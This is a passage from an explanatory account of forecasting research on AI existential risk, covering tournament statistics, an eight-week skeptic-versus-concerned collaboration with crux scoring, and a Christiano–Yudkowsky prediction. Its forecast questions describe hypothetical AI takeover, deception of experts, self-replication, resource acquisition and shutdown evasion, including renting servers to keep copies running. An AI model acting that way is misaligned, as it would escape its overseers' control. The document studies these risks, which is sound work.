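One problem is that scores on a few dozen questions reflect luck as well as skill, which weakens any correlation with them. The expected correlation is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the scores' reliability, the share of their variation that comes from lasting differences in skill. If the true correlation between skill and belief about AI risk were 0.3, and a fifth of the variation in scores reflected skill, the expected correlation would be 0.3 × √0.2, or about 0.13. With 169 people, a correlation would need to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant,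 so the study could easily miss a moderate link of this kind.

Most of the 38 questions also had little to do with AI. A person's score combined judgments about language models with judgments about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, and skill at judging those other topics may be a poor guide to who understands AI. A score based only on the AI questions would be more relevant but even noisier, because there were so few of them.

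More resolved questions would help with both problems, but not with the similarity of the forecasts themselves. Before any results were in, Karger compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found that their median short-range forecasts hardly differed. He therefore expected the accuracy results to be "muddy". Avital Morris, writing with the institute, concludes that if both camps expect the same results in 2030, those results cannot show which camp is right about 2100. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 whatever happens.

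The surprises in AI could still affect the long-range forecasts by leading people to expect powerful systems sooner. In a survey after the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could cheaply replace human labor or change the world as profoundly, would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who replied raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 percent. Faster progress would therefore raise both groups' estimates but leave most of the relative gap between them.

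### Superforecasters since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute has since begun asking similar people about AI more regularly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces LEAP, a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts and 58 superforecasters estimated how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covers another wave, which included questions about AI speeding up its own development. That topic is closer to a crux, since the optimists' hope of correcting mistakes along the way depends on gradual growth.

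The panel's most relevant result so far comes from people who answered the same question in both summer 2025 and spring 2026. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale of technologies where 7 is comparable to credit cards, 8 to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, closing more than half of the gap in nine months. The superforecasters' median date for AGI, if it arrives this century, was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did, although the tournament used different definitions and participants.

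Superforecasters therefore seem to change their minds about AI, and events may have moved them more than the experts' arguments did in 2022. But the scale measures how much AI will matter, not how much harm it will do. In the same survey, 70 percent of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5 percent of experts. The two groups could agree completely on the pace of AI and still disagree about its danger.

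The next batch of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1 percent and the experts at 9 percent. The likelihood ratio would favor the experts' forecast by a factor of 9 if he has, and the superforecasters' by a factor of less than 1.1 if he has not. The institute also plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about extinction from those who do not.

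## Skeptics and concerned experts spend eight weeks on AI risk

Some readers of the 2022 tournament's results thought the two sides had failed to persuade each other because they had barely talked. These readers thought the superforecasters had never absorbed the case for AI risk, or the experts had spent too long among people who agreed with them. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran another project with 22 people, who discussed a single topic at much greater length. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project.

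The ultimate question was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which, for at least a million years, either world output stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below 1 million.

### Who took part and what they did

The 11 skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, came from the tournament. All had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent, and they had impressed the institute or their fellow participants with careful reasoning and a cooperative manner. For the concerned group, the institute wanted 11 people likely to put it above 10 percent. It started with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that paid for the project, then looked more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists at research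 organizations such as Epoch and Rethink Priorities. Several of the concerned participants also had strong public forecasting records.

The institute asked everyone for 3 to 10 hours a week and paid them by the hour. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Skeptics generally chose to spend longer on their forecasts, but they were also assigned a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky arguing that this may be the most important century in history, and most of them attended three question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The concerned group had no equivalent program on the case for skepticism. The design was therefore a more thorough test of whether skeptics can be persuaded to worry than of whether concerned people can be persuaded to worry less.

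Participants argued mostly on an online forum, where moderators started threads on the main disagreements and stepped in when an exchange turned combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had an hour-long call with one member of the other group. The two summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Staff moderated about 35 of these calls.

Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, and the institute turned the most promising into forecasting questions, about 11 every two weeks. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four more detailed ones. They estimated how likely each event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened. The institute then calculated what their forecast of a catastrophe should be if the event did not happen.

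This was only the first half of an adversarial collaboration as Kahneman's protocol defines it. The opponents searched for tests together, but almost all of the tests would take years to produce a result. Institute staff wrote the report, although participants suggested changes to how it interpreted their disagreements.

### Small changes, mostly for outside reasons

| Chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned |
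|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001–2% | 2.4–55% |

The starting medians match those of the optimist and pessimist in the earlier example on Bayes' rule. Over eight weeks, the concerned group's median odds fell from 333 times the skeptics' to about 208 times. Even this drop overstates the change, because the skeptics did not really move in either direction. Their median rose while their mean fell. Five of them raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one raised theirs only to correct a typing error.

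Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but only one of the six gave a reason that looks clearly like something a person might learn from an opponent, which was a better understanding of how often other species had gone extinct after humans appeared. Three cited the way governments and the public were starting to react to GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. One of these three, who dropped from 60 to 30 percent, pointed partly to a public statement by leading figures. Another went from 25 to 20 percent, the same change as in the group's median, because important people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. Of the other two participants, one had shifted some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, and one gave no reason.

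The three who responded to politics also raise a problem for the method, which depends on people knowing what would change their minds. When concerned participants forecast how particular AI policies would affect their estimates, they often expected little change. Yet within two months, attention from policymakers alone had led some of them to change their estimates substantially. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that this seems inconsistent.

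### Whether the two groups understood each other

The institute had four hypotheses about why the groups disagreed. One was that they did not understand each other and that more contact would reduce their disagreement. To check this, the institute asked everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side.

The concerned participants' summary of the skeptical case closely matched what skeptics had written: many things would have to go wrong, killing literally everyone is hard, and the case for danger is mostly theoretical. Skeptics summarized the concerned case nearly as well. They mentioned the speed of recent progress, the difficulty of alignment, the commercial pressure on developers, and instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid shutdown.

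A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, posted in March 2024, noticed that the skeptics' summary of the concerned case left out the first claim on the concerned group's own list. That claim was that humanity's survival requires many things to go right, several of them unlikely. The omission is serious because the claim is the mirror image of the skeptics' own leading argument. Some participants also complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the skeptics, and one skeptic was dissatisfied with the concerned group.

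Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against the misunderstanding hypothesis "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems right, because the evidence is largely their own comparison of the two sets of summaries. A stricter test would have mixed real arguments with imitations and asked each side to tell them apart. Still, the skeptics had worked on the subject for a median of 80 hours, so it is hard to believe that a 200-fold difference in odds persisted because they had never properly heard the other side.

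Hearing the arguments can matter much more to newcomers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk. Soares argued for 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, from Harvard's physics department, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded.

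Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to 60–80 percent. The mean rose by only about 6 points, and 61 percent did not change their answer. Of the 15 who had previously heard a little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

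The attendees had chosen to hear a talk about AI killing everyone, and they answered the second survey straight after it, when they may have felt some pressure to agree. The speaker was also one of the study's two authors. The result shows that an hour of argument can change newcomers' views, at least for an evening, but it does not show whether their new views were more accurate. Still, the pattern fits what happened in 2023. An argument works best on people who have not heard it before, and all the skeptics had already taken part in the 2022 tournament.

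### What the answers in 2030 could change

Another hypothesis was that the groups expected different things from the next few years. They did disagree on some questions, such as whether by 2030 the US government would require AI systems to be tested before deployment. The median concerned participant gave this an 80 percent chance, and the median skeptic gave it 10 percent. But the typical participant on each side said the answer would not change their forecast of catastrophe at all. The groups agreed on other questions. For example, both gave a 20 percent chance that one American party's supporters would be at least twice as likely as the other's to see AI as a top priority.

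A question could bring the groups closer together only if people disagreed about the answer and would change their minds on learning it. The best question found was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5 percent, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

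This is partly arithmetic. Someone whose forecast is 0.1 percent can consistently give at most a 10 percent chance to learning something that would raise it to 1 percent, because 10 percent of 1 percent is already 0.1 percent. Skeptics could be badly wrong about the near future, but they could not consistently expect to find that out.

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the questions they examined do not explain most of the disagreement. That conclusion is fair, but participants considered only one event at a time. If several of the alarming events happened together, skeptics might change their views much more than any single forecast suggests. The institute had hoped to find stronger cruxes and invited readers to suggest some.

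### Similar odds of disaster, centuries apart

The groups agreed more about the longer term. Both expected "powerful AI", meaning AI that outperforms humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant cognitive domains, to arrive by 2100. The median probability was 90 percent among the skeptics and 88 percent in the concerned group. But they disagreed about when AI would then displace humans as the main force determining the future. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics, and three of the 11 skeptics said it would never happen.

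Skeptics gave several reasons for this delay of centuries. The last few percent of tasks might need humans for a long time, as has happened with self-driving cars. Physical skills might lag far behind mental ones, and AI might run short of useful training data. Society might decide against using the technology. Skeptics saw a 20 percent chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, compared with 4 percent in the concerned group. Concerned participants replied that human-level AI would speed up AI research itself, and that a system without robots could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it.

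At a participant's suggestion, the institute also asked about a broader set of severe harms from AI, including extinction, a halving of the human population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale.

| Severe harm from AI | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

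(The columns do not add up to 100 because each figure is a separate median.)

The skeptics thus saw about a 30 percent chance of severe harm within a thousand years, and the concerned group 40 percent. The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours gave this finding the most prominence in its newsletter *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024). The skeptics' estimate is striking, but it resolves less of the dispute than it seems to. They place most of the risk after 2100, which would give people generations to prepare, while the concerned group expects most of it within a lifetime. Much of the agreement also comes from counting severe harms short of existential catastrophe. The skeptics' 7.6 percent for severe harm before 2100 is about 60 times their forecast for an existential catastrophe in the same period. And most evidence about forecasting skill covers questions that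 resolve within two years, so nobody knows whether forecasts for 3023 are informative.

The survey is more useful for showing where the groups disagree about outcomes before 2100. The concerned group gave a 12 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction intentionally and 3 percent that it would do so by accident, while skeptics gave 0.02 and 0.01 percent. The gap was much smaller for people using AI to cause extinction, at 0.5 and 0.03 percent. Skeptics gave a higher chance than the concerned group (4 percent against 2) that human misuse of AI would cause a large drop in well-being. So the skeptics thought AI could be powerful and harmful, but they doubted that AI systems would acquire goals that lead them to kill everyone. One skeptic asked who in their right mind would try to eradicate cockroaches from every inch of the earth. Concerned participants answered that an AI could kill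 everyone without having that as its goal, because almost any ambitious goal requires resources that people are using.

The groups also disagreed about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in any year before 2070. The concerned group's median forecast was 43 percent and the skeptics' was 2 percent, and every skeptic's forecast was lower than every concerned participant's. The outcome might not settle their dispute about AI risk, however, because both groups were divided over what such growth would mean. Ten participants thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Some would take an AI-driven boom as evidence that people can control powerful AI, while others would take it as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

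### Which outcome needs explaining

The last hypothesis was that the dispute stems from broader disagreements about how the world works. Skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and theories about the future usually fail. Concerned participants more often started from the history of species, in which others have often gone extinct after a more intelligent species, such as humans, arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI will kill everyone or that humans will survive alongside something smarter than they are.

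A concerned participant described the difference as "default-success" versus "default-failure". Skeptics list the things that must all go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned participants do the same with the things that must all go right for humanity to survive. Suppose each list has five items, each with a 50 percent chance given the ones before it. The skeptics' list then implies about a 3 percent chance of extinction, and the concerned participants' list about a 3 percent chance of survival. Both calculations can be correct for their own lists, so the disagreement is over whether the lists are right, and in particular whether they leave out other routes to the same outcome.

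The groups also trusted different people. Skeptics would be most influenced if superforecasters became more worried, and the concerned group if respected alignment researchers became less worried. The median skeptic would not change their forecast at all if those alignment researchers changed their minds.

This hypothesis is plausible but has the weakest evidence of the four. It rests mostly on the institute's reading of what participants wrote. One commenter on the summary objected that greater trust in long theoretical arguments counts as a worldview only if concerned people show it on other subjects too. If they rely on such arguments only for AI, the commenter argued, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past needs theory, since history cannot supply the evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues would like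 to know whether the same difference appears in other debates. They also wonder whether personality plays a part, because skeptics met deadlines and answered email more reliably, but they did not measure personality.

People with different worldviews can still agree on policy. Many skeptics considered their own forecasts worryingly high. One thought a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25 percent chance, because both were "too damn high".

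### Criticisms of the project

A commenter who shares much of the concerned group's worry objected to the focus on extinction and collapse. The commenter expects that an AI takeover would usually leave some people alive and the economy growing rapidly, but with humans permanently out of power, and estimated that the Forecasting Research Institute's definition covers only about a quarter of the existential risk from AI takeover. The institute replied that it had first wanted a broader definition but could not write satisfactory resolution criteria for one, and that its concerned advisers thought the narrower version captured enough. It had also asked about the chance that more than 60 percent of people would die within five years, and the medians were still 32 percent for the concerned group and 1 percent for the skeptics.

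That definition excludes a takeover that most people survive. A question about permanent loss of control might have shown a smaller or larger gap. The definition also affected the results, because one of the six concerned participants who moved toward the skeptics did so by reclassifying part of the danger as takeover.

Other criteria were also unclear. The question about AI displacing humans did not specify whether displacement included people choosing to follow AI advisers that served their interests, or gradually merging with machines. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that the question was "highly imperfect", and the dates 2045 and 2450 may partly reflect different ideas of what displacement means. On the LessWrong copy of the institute's summary, a reader asked what counts as evading shutdown in METR's tests. Renting servers from several companies and keeping copies of itself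 running would be far easier for a model than breaking into secured computing centers, so two people could give that crux the same probability while imagining very different events.

Recruitment is a further weakness. Open Philanthropy funded the project and supplied one of the experts who briefed the skeptics, and its staff recommended or approved concerned participants. The concerned group therefore represents one network's case for concern, and other pessimists might have argued differently. Under the resolution criteria, a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers would also decide whether AI had caused the catastrophe.

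The skeptics were also an unusual selection, and commenters disagreed about what to conclude from how little they changed their minds. One argued that if a long argument fails to move careful people with good forecasting records, its supporters should trust it less. A participant replied that the institute had chosen these people because they disagreed. One of the two domain experts among the skeptics said that selection explains why they started low, but that their forecasts could still have risen by a few points if the discussions had exposed holes in their thinking. This seems right, although people with firm, well-argued opinions are probably harder to move than most. The same reasoning applies to the concerned group, whom the skeptics' arguments also largely failed to persuade.

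With 11 people in each group, a median is one person's forecast. Participants also disagreed considerably within their groups, so the project may have compared several schools of thought rather than two. Their conditional forecasts were sometimes unstable. One question was about two separate events, by 2030, in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. After ten minutes on this question, concerned participants gave a median forecast of 37 percent for catastrophe if those events happened. After about an hour on a more detailed version, their median was 17 percent, lower than their initial forecast of catastrophe. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6 to 90 percent.

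## Measuring how much a question could settle

Rosenberg and colleagues scored each candidate crux in the 2023 project on two measures, using the participants' forecasts. Value of information (VOI) is how much a person expects the answer to one question to change their belief on another. Value of discrimination (VOD) is how much two people's disagreement should narrow or widen, on average, once they learn the answer.

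### Value of information

Call the ultimate question U and the crux C, and write P(U|C) for the probability of U if C happens. A consistent person's current forecast is the average of what they would believe after a yes and after a no, weighted by how likely they think each answer is:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C)

Participants stated P(U), P(C) and P(U|C), and the researchers calculated P(U|¬C) from this equation. In their example, someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent and sees a 35 percent chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can replicate itself and avoid shutdown. If that happens, this person will raise their forecast of catastrophe to 28 percent. The equation then implies that they will lower it to 15.7 percent if it doesn't happen.

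The researchers could have averaged the changes in percentage points, but they thought a move from 0.1 to 0.2 percent often matters more than one from 15 to 18. They used the log score instead, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Suppose someone moves from forecast p to forecast q. If q is right, the average improvement in their log score is a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

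D(q‖p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

VOI is the average divergence over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C)‖P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C)‖P(U))

With base-10 logarithms, the divergence in the example is 0.00797 after a yes and 0.00267 after a no. VOI is therefore 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267, or about 0.0045.

That number is hard to interpret without comparing it with the VOI of the best possible question, which is whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Knowing the answer would move this person's forecast to 100 or 0 percent, for a VOI of 0.217. The replication question's VOI is 2.08 percent of this maximum, about the same share as for the concerned group's highest-ranked questions.

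### Why a skeptic cannot expect to be alarmed

The first equation also gives a general limit on how much change a skeptic can consistently expect. Since P(C) × P(U|C) cannot exceed P(U), the chance of learning something that raises a forecast to x is at most P(U)/x. For someone whose forecast is 0.1 percent, the chance of it rising to 50 percent is at most one in 500.

One skeptic ran into this limit during the project. On a call, they guessed there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that events over the next seven years would change their forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upward. They then thought the forecast might be too low and raised it from one in 100 million to one in 10 million.

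Other participants gave inconsistent probabilities. For example, a person cannot consistently put the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent and also see a 10 percent chance of an event that would raise it to 50 percent, because that event alone implies a risk of at least 5 percent. The researchers asked for revisions in such cases and dropped six of the 647 sets of forecasts because they stayed inconsistent.

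The limit also lowers the highest VOI a skeptic can get from any question. The maximum is about 0.0034 for someone at 0.1 percent and 0.244 for someone at 25 percent, about 70 times as high. It is therefore fairer to compare the groups by the percentage of each person's maximum. The median skeptic's best question reached 9.5 percent of the maximum, compared with 5.3 percent for the median concerned participant. Both figures are probably too high, because choosing the best of more than 30 rough guesses favors guesses that happened to be too large.

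How much skeptics expect to learn also depends on how likely they think each event is, and they could be wrong about that. The researchers therefore recalculated the skeptics' VOI using the concerned group's probabilities for the events, but kept the skeptics' own judgments of what each event would mean. For the in-depth version of the replication question, the skeptics' median VOI rose about 120-fold, and the question moved from eighth to second in their ranking. If the concerned group is right about the next few years, skeptics will learn far more from those years than they expect.

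### Value of discrimination

VOD starts from a measure of how far apart two people are. It adds up what each would gain in log score, on average, by switching to the other's forecast if the other is right. For forecasts a and b, the sum simplifies to:

disagreement = (a − b) × (log odds of a − log odds of b)

VOD is the current disagreement minus the expected disagreement after the question is answered. A question with a positive VOD is a convergent crux, and one with a negative VOD is a divergent crux.

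Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, who thinks extinction from AI is 1 percent likely, and Bob, who thinks it is 40 percent likely. Both think extinction would be 90 percent likely if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1 percent likely otherwise. But Alice gives such growth a 1 percent chance, and Bob gives it 44 percent. Learning whether this growth happens would remove more than 99 percent of their expected disagreement.

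The question works so well because Alice and Bob agree on what the answer would mean but disagree about what it will be. Both conditions are necessary. If they gave the growth the same probability, each person's present forecast would be an average of their two possible future forecasts, with the same weights for both people, so the average gap between them could not be smaller than today's gap. On the log scale too, VOD can never be positive for two people who agree on how likely the crux is.

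People who disagree about how likely the crux is also disagree about how far apart they should expect to end up, so the researchers had to choose a single probability for both. They used the geometric mean of the two people's odds, which gives about 8 percent for Alice and Bob.

### Which questions ranked highest

The table shows median forecasts for some of the 2030 questions, with the median share of the maximum VOI that each question captured.

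| Event by 2030 | Probability, skeptics | Probability, concerned | Share of maximum, skeptics | Share of maximum, concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster puts AI risk at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 20% | 0 | 2.43% |
| Declared war between major powers lasting a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0 | 2.04% |
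| Evaluator finds replication, resource acquisition and shutdown evasion | 1% | 25% | 0.90% | 1.35% |
| Superforecasters expect a technology able to cause extinction by 2100 | 20% | 40% | 0.45% | 0 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | 20% | 10% | 0 | 0.29% |
| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 70% | 65% | 0 | 0.48% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year | 10% | 25% | 0 | 0 |

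Each group's top question was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants saw a change of mind among people they trust as a sign that new evidence had appeared, so participants probably did not mean that they would simply defer. But such questions make poor tests, because nobody can design an experiment around them without first asking what would persuade the peers.

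The question about alignment researchers was also the most divergent crux. In one example, a concerned participant starts at 30 percent and a skeptic at one in a billion. The concerned participant would drop to 15 percent if the alignment researchers became less worried and rise to about 34 percent if they did not. The skeptic would not move in either case. Both participants thought the alignment researchers would probably not change their minds, so the gap was more likely to widen.

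Several popular topics were nearly useless. Faster economic growth in the United States would not change the median forecast in either group. Some participants recalled that growth had exceeded 4 percent in the late 1990s, and many saw no clear link between growth and AI risk. Questions about AI systems writing published review articles and top-ten apps also scored zero for both groups.

A zero can also come from bad resolution criteria. Both groups thought instrumental convergence was important, yet a question about whether four peer-reviewed studies would demonstrate it scored zero. One participant thought such a demonstration would be too easy to mean much, and another said the answer depended entirely on who was judging.

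With 11 people in each group, much of the ranking could be due to chance. To test this, the researchers drew many random samples of 11 from the same participants, with repeats allowed, and recalculated each question's median VOI in every sample. The concerned group's question about alignment researchers nearly always stayed near the top. The skeptics' question about superforecasters ranked above each of the others in about 75 percent of samples, but the order of most of their lower-ranked questions was largely due to chance.

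### The best shared crux

The replication question was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions together. The next most common crux was best for only seven pairs. The project's main estimate of how much the replication question would narrow the disagreement comes from the median pair, whom the researchers call Blake and Yael.

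| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Forecast of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Forecast after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Forecast after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The compromise probability of a yes is about 22 percent. On the log scale, the pair's expected disagreement falls by 5.35 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues reduce the 22.7-point gap by that percentage, which gives 21.48 points. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives about 21.7. Either way, the best shared question found in eight weeks is expected to narrow this pair's gap by about one percentage point.

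A yes would push Blake and Yael further apart. Its likelihood ratio is about 1.5 for Yael and only 1.1 for Blake, so it is weak evidence for both. The expected narrowing comes from a no, which is more likely and would reassure Yael a little.

Yael should not expect even that narrowing. With Yael's own 31.5 percent chance of a yes, the average future gap is still 22.7 points, while with Blake's 15 percent it is about 20.9. The project's estimate lies between the two because it assumes Yael is somewhat too confident of a yes. It is a reasonable compromise, but it matches neither person's expectation.

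Other participants would react much more strongly. Two skeptics would raise their forecasts to 5 percent after a yes, one from 0.02 percent and the other from 0.5 percent. One of them feared a self-copying AI that nobody could track down. Five concerned participants would raise their forecasts by 5 to 20 percentage points, but another would drop from 60 percent to 3 percent. This person doubted that anyone would let a powerful, misaligned system attempt these things in an open environment, and thought that a system that openly showed such abilities without causing a disaster was probably aligned. Some participants therefore disagree about whether a yes on even the strongest shared crux should raise or lower their forecasts.

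### What would count as an answer

Most of these questions have deadlines around 2030 but can resolve to yes earlier. The next table gives the median forecasts of catastrophe that participants said they would make after each answer. Each figure is a separate median, so a row does not describe any one person.

| Event | Skeptics, yes | Skeptics, no | Concerned, yes | Concerned, no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
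| Replication, resources and shutdown evasion | 1.00% | 0.10% | 25% | 22.8% |
| Famous mathematics problem | 0.12% | 0.10% | 20% | 23.8% |
| 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 0.12% | 0.12% | 25% | 16% |
| Sustained deception of human experts | 0.22% | 0.10% | 18% | 21.3% |
| Developer tries to disable a power-seeking system | 0.20% | 0.12% | 30% | 17.8% |

The replication question has the strictest criteria. METR or a project with similar aims must conclude that leading models can make detailed, workable plans for copying themselves without human help, obtain the resources they need, and resist attempts to shut them down outside a controlled environment. The models must have all three abilities, either in real conditions or in tests that closely simulate them. An isolated escape from a test environment would not be enough, and neither would copying alone. Some participants expected evading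 shutdown to be by far the hardest part, because cloud computing leaves logs that people could use to trace the copies. If evaluators disagree, a panel decides what most of them believe.

It is somewhat unclear what skeptics committed themselves to here. The main results give their median forecast after a yes as 1 percent, which is ten times their starting forecast, but an appendix gives it as 0.25 percent, which is only two and a half times.

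The mathematics question covers the Collatz conjecture, the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's list from 1900 and the unsolved Millennium Prize Problems. It requires only that a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers judge that prompts to an AI system identified the key pieces of a solution, so people can do much of the remaining work. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis found this way would qualify, since the hypothesis is on both lists. By the two groups' own forecasts, such a result should barely change how worried the skeptics are and, if anything, should make the concerned group slightly less worried. The skeptics also thought it more likely than the concerned group did.

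For the coding question, an AI must "reliably" produce bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines, so one impressive program would not settle it. A yes could not have changed many minds, because most participants already expected it. For example, if someone gives the disputed claim a 25 percent chance and a yes a 65 percent chance, a yes can raise their estimate for the claim to at most 38 percent if their probabilities are consistent.

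Two easily confused questions dealt with power-seeking. One requires a significant, concrete example of a leading model showing that it can deceive human experts over a sustained period. A single lie in a test would probably fall short. The other requires a developer to try to disable or destroy a system that cost at least $10 million to develop, after the system has autonomously done something from a list that includes hacking, manipulating people and taking computing resources. Hacking alone would not be enough, and it is unclear whether pausing a test or retraining the model would count as trying to disable or destroy it.

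Anyone who returns to these commitments will also have to decide what participants meant by "if this happens." They could have meant the effect of the event alone, or everything its occurrence would reveal about the world. Most seem to have meant the second. AI regulation, for example, might reduce the danger, but it might also pass only because AI had become frightening. If an event happens in a world very different from the one a participant pictured in 2023, they could reasonably depart from the number they gave.

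The institute planned its comparison for 2030, when most of the questions resolve, and left open how much to trust a group about 2100 if it had been right about 2030. It also published a calculator for both scores and invited readers to find better cruxes. Under the institute's scoring, a better crux would need opponents who agree beforehand on what each answer means but disagree strongly about which answer to expect. *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark of information discovery, cites the project.

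## The Christiano–Yudkowsky prediction on the Mathematical Olympiad

In late 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped pioneer training AI on human feedback, looked for a question on which their predictions differed. Both took the danger of advanced AI seriously, but they disagreed about whether progress toward it would be smooth or abrupt. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* calls Christiano a gradualist, who expects continuous progress, and Yudkowsky a catastrophist, who expects a sudden transition at around human-level ability. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the argument to a 2008 debate in which the economist Robin Hanson told Yudkowsky that AI would change the world as gradually as farming and industry had.

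Christiano put the dispute in economic terms. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In a hard takeoff, the one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year doubling. He put the probability of a hard takeoff at about 30 percent.

### Looking for something to bet on

The exchange began in September, when Yudkowsky commented live on Christiano's essay about takeoff speeds in a discussion the two later published. When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky turned to betting, Christiano offered to bet on almost anything, partly because Yudkowsky kept saying that reality surprises people like Christiano. Yudkowsky thought it would be very hard to find an event that he gave a 75 percent chance of happening within five years and Christiano gave 25 percent, because he did not consider the future that predictable.

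Yudkowsky did name some events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within a four-year period before the world ends, or someone spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano did not expect the $10 trillion model until after people had faced the danger. He was happy to bet on growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet before 2045 unless the world ended, in which case Christiano would have to pay just before it did.

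They finally found a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Forecasters on Metaculus gave about an 8 percent chance that an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 under the rules of the IMO Grand Challenge competition. Yudkowsky doubled that to "at least 16%". Christiano first said 4 percent. He then considered how a very strong theorem-proving program would have done at the previous ten Olympiads, and judged that it could plausibly have won gold at two of them and might have at another four. He had forgotten how often a contestant can win gold by solving only four of the six problems, so he raised his forecast for gold to 8 percent. He kept 4 percent for the more difficult feat of solving the hardest problem, which is usually the sixth.

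Christiano published the forecasts in February 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Although the title calls it a bet, the two staked credibility rather than money. His 8 percent was close to the probability that the experts in the 2022 tournament on existential risk gave for nearly the same event.

### Scoring the forecasts

Each forecaster earns credit in proportion to the probability he gave to what happened. The ratio of the two probabilities is a likelihood ratio, and its base-2 logarithm is the gain in bits.

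| Outcome by 2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Ratio | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 8% | 16% | 2 | 1 bit for Yudkowsky |
| No gold | 92% | 84% | 1.1 | 1/8 bit for Christiano |

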